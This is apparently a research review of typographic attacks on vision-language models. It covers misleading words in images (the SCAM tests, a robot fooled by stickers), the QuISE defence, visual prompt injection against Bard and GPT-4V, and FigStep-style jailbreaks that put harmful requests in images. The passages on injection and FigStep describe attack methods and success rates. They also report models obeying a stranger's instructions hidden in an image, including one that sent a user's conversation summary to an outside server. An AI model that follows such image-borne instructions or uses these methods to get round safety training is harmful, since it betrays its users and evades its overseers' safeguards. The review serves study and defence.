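| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
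| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Accuracy losses ranged from about 3 points for GPT-4o to about 59 for the LLaVA model with Llama 3, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 8. The LLaVA model's accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose the written word more often than the object.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text is a good substitute for handwriting, though this holds better for CLIP-type models than for large vision-language models. Among the CLIP-type models that did well on clean photographs, about 95% of the pictures that misled a model with handwritten text also misled it with digital text. For the large vision-language models the share was about 62%, so digital tests are less useful for predicting which pictures will cause errors, although they can give a fair idea of the overall error rate.

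### Encoder or language model?

Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that large vision-language models inherit their weakness to misleading words from their image encoders, and that a larger language model can compensate for it. The poor results of the smaller LLaVA models fit this explanation, because their encoder also did badly on its own.

Westerhoff and colleagues also tried replacing that encoder, with less encouraging results. They trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with a CLIP encoder that had lost only 25 points on SCAM, compared with 65 for the original encoder. The new model scored 45.5% on the handwritten notes and 89.7% on the clean photographs, compared with 54.7% and 97.2% for the original LLaVA-1.5. The misleading words therefore lowered both models' scores by about the same amount, 44 points for the new model and 42 for the original. The researchers call the experiment preliminary.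 They used a single small language model and didn't adjust the training settings for the new encoder. The result shows that a more resistant encoder is not enough by itself, though the encoder may still play a role.

Gemma 3's low score on SCAM is also hard to explain by its encoder. Google built Gemma 3 on a version of SigLIP, a CLIP-type model. SigLIP models of a similar size scored 84 to 86% on SCAM by themselves, but the 12B version of Gemma 3 scored only 52.0%. Liu and colleagues found that switching off the text-reading heads in the encoders of such models helped very little.

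There is better evidence that the language model matters. The three LLaVA-1.6 models in SCAM share an image encoder, yet the 34B version lost 14 points while the others lost about 40. Cheng and colleagues found a similar difference on TypoD, where LLaVA-1.6 lost 32.8 points with a 13B language model and 16.3 with a 34B one.

But size may not be the reason. The 34B version uses a different language model, Yi, and the 7B and 13B versions did equally badly. Gemma 3 got worse between 4B and 12B before improving at 27B. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL scored 63.0% under attack at 4B, 70.1% at 8B and 65.0% at 30B, although the 30B model uses only about 3B of its parameters at a time. InternVL3.5 scored 58.2% at 8B and 53.1% at 14B. How developers trained the language model, and how they trained it to work with images, may matter as much as its size.

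Westerhoff and colleagues also added the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to their prompt, and it made almost no difference. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict this, most of the gain came from asking the model to describe the picture. The SCAM prompt allowed only "(a)" or "(b)" as a reply, so the models could not describe the picture.

### Newer tests and a possible defence

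By 2026, small open models had become much better at SCAM. In the August study by Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.7% on the handwritten notes and LLaVA-OneVision-8B scored 92.9%. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 99.1%. But the same three models scored 17.1%, 11.3% and 54.8% on the attacks that Qraitem and colleagues devised. Those pictures are harder to classify even without the misleading text, but the results suggest that a high score on SCAM does not reliably predict how well a model will perform against carefully chosen words.

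The defence that Lu and colleagues developed, QuISE, works without access to the model's internals. It first asks the model which pieces of text in the picture might affect its answer. Software then makes two copies of the picture, replacing those pieces with words that have nothing to do with the question or the scene, and using different words in each copy. If y₀ is the model's answer to the original picture and y₁ and y₂ are its answers to the copies, the final answer is

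y₁ if y₁ = y₂ and both are valid answers; otherwise y₀.

The second copy is meant to protect questions that require reading. If a user asks about the number on a sign, replacing the number will usually produce two different answers or none, so the method uses the original picture instead.

On 8,558 attacked pictures, QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 46.8% to 78.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 72.7% to 85.8%. Asking the models to inspect the picture for suspicious text before answering raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy only to 52.0% and slightly lowered GPT-4.1-mini's to 71.9%. The safeguard for reading works only in part. On ordinary pictures with questions about their text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept about 80% of its original score with QuISE, compared with about 40% when only one edited copy was used.

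Misleading words can also cause physical errors when a robot relies on CLIP. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated a household robot that had to find, pick up and deliver an object. They placed a sticker naming the object on the robot's route. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials, usually the sticker itself, but three times a knife in front of the sticker. The robot stored CLIP's label in a map of the room and didn't check it again before grasping, so one early error could determine the outcome.

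Without a sticker, the robot could do the task, or all of it except the final placement, in only 59 of the 1,199 trials. Its original software was not vulnerable to the attack; Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to imitate other robots that depend on it. Their results show how a labelling error can spread through such a system but reveal little about robots that use a large vision-language model.

No published test of misleading labels appears to cover the leading models of late 2026. The closest is *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, September 2026), which tested reading in six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each of its 300 pictures contains two phrases in the same place, one in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. At 512 × 512 pixels, people read the outlined phrase correctly in 99.7% of the pictures and the shaded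 one in 96.3%. The models read most of the outlined phrases, but none read more than 1% of the shaded ones, even with instructions that explained where to look.

When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read 93.7 to 100% of the shaded phrases. The models can therefore read both kinds of lettering, but which kind they read depends on the size of the picture. An attacker could use this to show a model different words from the ones a person would notice, although the study didn't test whether such words change a model's answers about the rest of the picture.

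## From misleading labels to harmful requests written in images

In 2023, when instruction-following models gained image input, people moved from putting misleading words in pictures to writing whole sentences, to test whether a model would act on them.

### Evidence, instructions and requests

A typographic attack puts a misleading word in an image, such as a note reading "teapot" on a mug, so the word and the object's appearance give conflicting evidence of what the object is.

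In visual prompt injection, text in an image gives the model an instruction that conflicts with the user's. For example, a user asks for a description of a picture, and a sentence in the picture tells the model to say hello instead. A model that answers "Hello" has followed an instruction from someone other than the user, rather than mistaken one object for another.

In a typographic jailbreak, the user is the attacker. As a harmless example, suppose a film company has trained its chatbot never to reveal endings. The chatbot refuses when a user types a question about an ending, so the user uploads an image of the question and asks the chatbot to answer it. If the chatbot reveals the ending, it has read the image correctly and done what the user wanted, but its training to refuse has failed.

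A model that never took a mug for a teapot could therefore still obey the stranger's sentence or give away the ending.

### Models that obey a picture

*Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard* (Rehberger, 2023) is an early first-hand account of visual prompt injection. In July 2023, soon after Google added image upload to its chatbot Bard, security researcher Johann Rehberger asked Bard to describe a picture that contained instructions. Bard followed them and produced a "Rickroll", an internet prank built on a Rick Astley song.

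OpenAI began making GPT-4V widely available that September. Within three weeks, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) had collected several examples in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*. The sentence about saying hello comes from one of them, a test by Meet Patel. In another, by Riley Goodside, a picture that looked blank to a person got GPT-4V to advertise a sale at a cosmetics shop. Rehberger showed that an image could also make GPT-4V send a summary of the user's earlier conversation to an outside server.

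Willison treated these as a new form of prompt injection, which people had been discussing for 13 months as a problem with typed text, and didn't mention CLIP. The 2026 paper *Image-based Prompt Injection* separates direct injection, where the attacker's instruction is in the prompt itself, from indirect injection, where it is in outside material such as a web page. This distinction applies to both typed text and images. Indirect injection can harm users who only asked about a picture from someone else.

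Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, measured how often such attacks work. They chose two tasks for each of 500 pictures. They gave the model one task in the user's text and added written instructions to the picture to ignore that task and do the other. They counted an attack as successful only if the model did the attacker's task alone and did it correctly.

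The attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time against GPT-4V and 6.6% of the time against Google's Gemini. For the open models LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, the rates were between 0.6% and 1.8%. Models that were better at reading long text tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.861. This evidence is suggestive at best, because with only five models a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

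The models followed the same instruction more often when it was given as text than when it appeared in an image. This was true even of GPT-4V, which could read the images well, so poor reading can't fully explain the difference. Models may give less weight to instructions in images.

LLaVA-1.5 followed the written instructions less than 1% of the time, although a single wrong word had cut its accuracy by almost half in the study by Cheng and colleagues. GPT-4V had handled random wrong words fairly well but was the most likely to follow the instructions. Length probably explains some of LLaVA-1.5's resistance, since the instructions averaged 134 characters and it struggled to read that much text. Still, a model's vulnerability to misleading labels is evidently a poor guide to whether it will follow written instructions.

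Warnings also affect the two problems differently. When Kimura and colleagues told GPT-4V to ignore instructions in the image, the attack's success rate fell from 15.8% to 1.8%. In the SCAM tests, a warning about typographic attacks made almost no difference. It may be easier for a model to disregard a command than to stop using a word as a clue, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

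### FigStep and the gap in safety training

In *FigStep*, the best-known study of typographic jailbreaks, Gong, Ran and colleagues (November 2023) used GPT-4 to write 500 questions on ten topics restricted by the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. They put the questions to open models as plain text, then with the request in an image and only harmless text beside it. In a later version of the paper, which covers six models from the LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM families, the average attack success rate was 44.8% for plain text and 82.5% for images.

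A request counted as successful if any of five attempts worked, which makes both figures higher than the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − p)⁵.

A rate of 82.5% could therefore come from a p of 29%, and 44.8% from a p of 11%. These values of p are lower limits, because some requests succeed much more easily than others. Gong and colleagues also ran the attack on a smaller set of 50 questions with almost all randomness in the models' answers turned off, so repeated attempts gave nearly the same result. The attack still succeeded for 82% of the questions on LLaVA, 58% on MiniGPT-4 and 44% on CogVLM.

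The choice of topics probably helps to explain why plain text worked so often. Three of the ten topics are legal, financial and health advice, and one sample question is whether a headache is a sign of a brain tumour. Answering it may break a usage policy, but few people would consider it dangerous. By contrast, one version of MiniGPT-4 refused every plain-text request on 150 questions about illegal activities, hate speech and malware.

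Human judges and an AI judge both found that harmful requests succeeded more often when written in images than in plain text. On the 50-question set, the human judges put the success rate at 10 to 32% for text and 82 to 92% for images. The AI judge's figures were lower, at 8 to 18% for text and 64 to 72% for images.

Gong and colleagues had reworded the questions for the image version, so the wording could have caused the difference. To check this, they gave MiniGPT-4 the same reworded requests as typed text, changing the accompanying instruction only to refer to text instead of an image. Of the 50 requests, 28% received the highest harmfulness score in at least one of five attempts when typed, compared with 82% when shown as images. Presenting the requests as images therefore made a large difference even with the same wording.

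In the later version of the paper, however, putting the question into an image with its original wording worked less well than plain text on two of the three models tested. The high success rates depended on both the image and the rewording.

Gong and colleagues concluded that the models' safety training, which used text, did not extend to visual input. The best evidence comes from the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, a language model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the layer that connects Llama 2 to the image encoder, so Llama 2's safety training was intact. In the first version of the study, this model answered only 19% of the typed requests but 96% of those in images.

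The researchers also compared how this kind of model represents harmless and harmful requests internally. In a two-dimensional plot, the two kinds of request formed separate groups when they were typed but were mixed together when they appeared in images. Reducing the representations to two dimensions can distort the distances between them, but the plot fits the explanation that the model didn't recognize harmful requests as harmful when they came from an image.

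The evidence is weaker for the other models in the first version. Llama 2 was the only underlying language model whose developers had explicitly reported safety training. Some of the other models already answered most of the typed requests, so a jailbreak had little to bypass. Across the five models in that version, putting the request in an image raised the success rate by 4 to 77 points.

OpenAI prepared for this kind of attack before releasing GPT-4V. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes testing the model with screenshots of a large set of known text jailbreaks. The company added training examples that combined pictures with text, and used software to read text in uploaded images and check it for harmful content. With these measures in place, GPT-4V refused 100% of a set of harmful requests shown as screenshots.

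Gong and colleagues nevertheless reported a success rate of 34% on GPT-4V, compared with 18% for plain text, counting a request as successful if any of ten attempts worked. On GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the rates were 48% and 28%. These results don't directly contradict OpenAI's, since the requests and counting rules were different, but they suggest that a model can score perfectly on screenshots of known requests and still be quite vulnerable.

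### What FigStep took from the attack on CLIP

The first version of FigStep cites the 2021 article by Goh and colleagues and describes their attack on CLIP. Gong and colleagues write there that their work "follows the idea of typographic attack", so the 2021 attack directly influenced FigStep. The later version no longer cites that article but does cite the study by Qraitem and colleagues.

By contrast, the GPT-4V system card cites neither the CLIP article nor any other work on typographic attacks, although OpenAI's own researchers had discovered them. The discovery may still have influenced the card, but its account of jailbreaks in images starts from text jailbreaks. Kimura and colleagues, however, explicitly describe the attack on CLIP as an early form of visual prompt injection, and they identify the use of whole sentences as the main change since then.

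The influence of typographic attacks on jailbreak researchers doesn't establish that the two kinds of attack have the same cause inside the models. All the models tested in FigStep used CLIP-type image encoders, so the study can't show whether a different kind of encoder would have made the attack less effective. The study does show that legibility matters. When the researchers wrote the requests by hand, as in the original iPod test, the attack's success rate, as scored by the AI judge, fell from 72% to 22% on MiniGPT-4 and from 64% to 30% on CogVLM, but only from 72% to 64% on LLaVA.

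### Reading a request and complying with it

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (April 2026) examined the role of reading more closely. They gave four models 1,000 harmful prompts, both as typed text and as images of the text in twelve font sizes. They call these attacks typographic prompt injection, but the user supplies the harmful request, so they are typographic jailbreaks in the sense used here. The prompts already contained techniques for getting past safety training, and the researchers turned off the providers' filters for the three commercial models. The success rates therefore reflect the models themselves rather than the products people normally use.

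| Model | Image, smallest lettering | Image, best of twelve sizes | Typed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 7.7 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 21.6 | 46.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.0 | 75.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9 | 48.2 | 48.9 |

Every model was least vulnerable to the smallest lettering. The attack's success rate rose quickly as the text became legible, then levelled off. Heavily blurring readable images lowered the rate from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral. A model evidently has to read at least some of the request for the attack to work.

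But a model can read a request in an image and still not comply. GPT-4o and Claude complied much less often with legible images than with typed text, even at the most effective size. This is the opposite of the FigStep result, and it held for all four types of prompt in the collection. Mistral was also somewhat less vulnerable to images, while Qwen3-VL showed almost no difference.

Better safety training for images could explain the lower rates, but so could a weaker tendency to follow instructions in images, which Kimura and colleagues had found even with harmless tasks. About a quarter of the prompts contained character strings that a computer had optimized to overcome a model's refusals. On GPT-4o, these prompts worked 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as images, and they account for more than half of the overall drop. The strings depend on an exact sequence of characters, which a model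 may not read correctly from an image. The overall gap between text and images therefore can't be used to measure how well safety training covers images.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether success depends on how closely an image's embedding matches that of the text it contains. This is the same kind of comparison that CLIP makes between a picture and a caption. The researchers scaled both embeddings to length one and measured the distance d between them, which has a simple relation to the cosine similarity s:

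d² = 2 − 2s.

A smaller distance means a closer match. The distances came from two embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding. With JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 for the smallest lettering to 1.090 for the largest, equivalent to a rise in cosine similarity from about 0.20 to 0.41. Across the twelve sizes, closer matches went with more successful attacks, and the correlation between distance and attack success was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the model under attack.

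Each of those correlations rests on only twelve averages, and the smallest sizes strongly influence them. Without the two smallest sizes, the published averages for JinaCLIP give a correlation of −0.57 for Qwen3-VL, −0.13 for Mistral, 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Claude. With Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the correlation is again negative for Qwen3-VL and Mistral, near zero for GPT-4o and positive for Claude. So once Claude could read the text, attacks with a closer match tended to be less successful.

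Differences between types of prompt don't support a general link either. The two types whose images matched their text most closely succeeded on GPT-4o in 0% and 4.9% of cases, while a type with a looser match succeeded in 38.4%. The original correlations most likely arose because both the embedding models and the models under attack have trouble reading tiny lettering.

The embeddings also came from separate models, so they don't show how GPT-4o or Claude processed the request. A more direct test of a shared mechanism would switch off the heads that carry written words in an open model's image encoder and check whether jailbreaks stop working along with misleading labels. Neither FigStep nor the study by Balakrishnan and colleagues did this.

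### Refusals in models from 2026

Newer models usually refuse a straightforward harmful request whether it arrives as text or as an image. *MUSE* (2026), a system for testing safety across different kinds of input, compared refusals of 200 harmful requests. These are the shares of requests that each model refused, in per cent:

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 96 |
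| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 94 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 71 |

GPT-4o had a lower refusal rate for images, but none of its valid responses to images counted as full compliance. The refusal rate leaves out answers that failed to address the request, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean more compliance. For the other models, the rates for text and images differ by at most four points, or about eight requests.

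These were single requests without an elaborate attempt to get past the model's safety training. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that every model it covered became substantially less safe under adversarial testing, both with text alone and with text and images together, despite good results on standard tests.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) reports jailbreak success rates of 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.7% for GPT-5, 33.4% for Qwen Omni and 41.2% for Pixtral Large, an open model from Mistral. These rates are averages across several languages and kinds of input, so they don't isolate the effect of images.

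In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models and found that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to harmful intent conveyed by images. One of their attacks succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent attack in text. Their attacks require the model to work out the harmful meaning from the image, which is harder than reading a plainly written request. The gap between text and images that Gong and colleagues described in 2023 therefore seems to have narrowed for plainly written requests but remained wide for at least some indirect ones.
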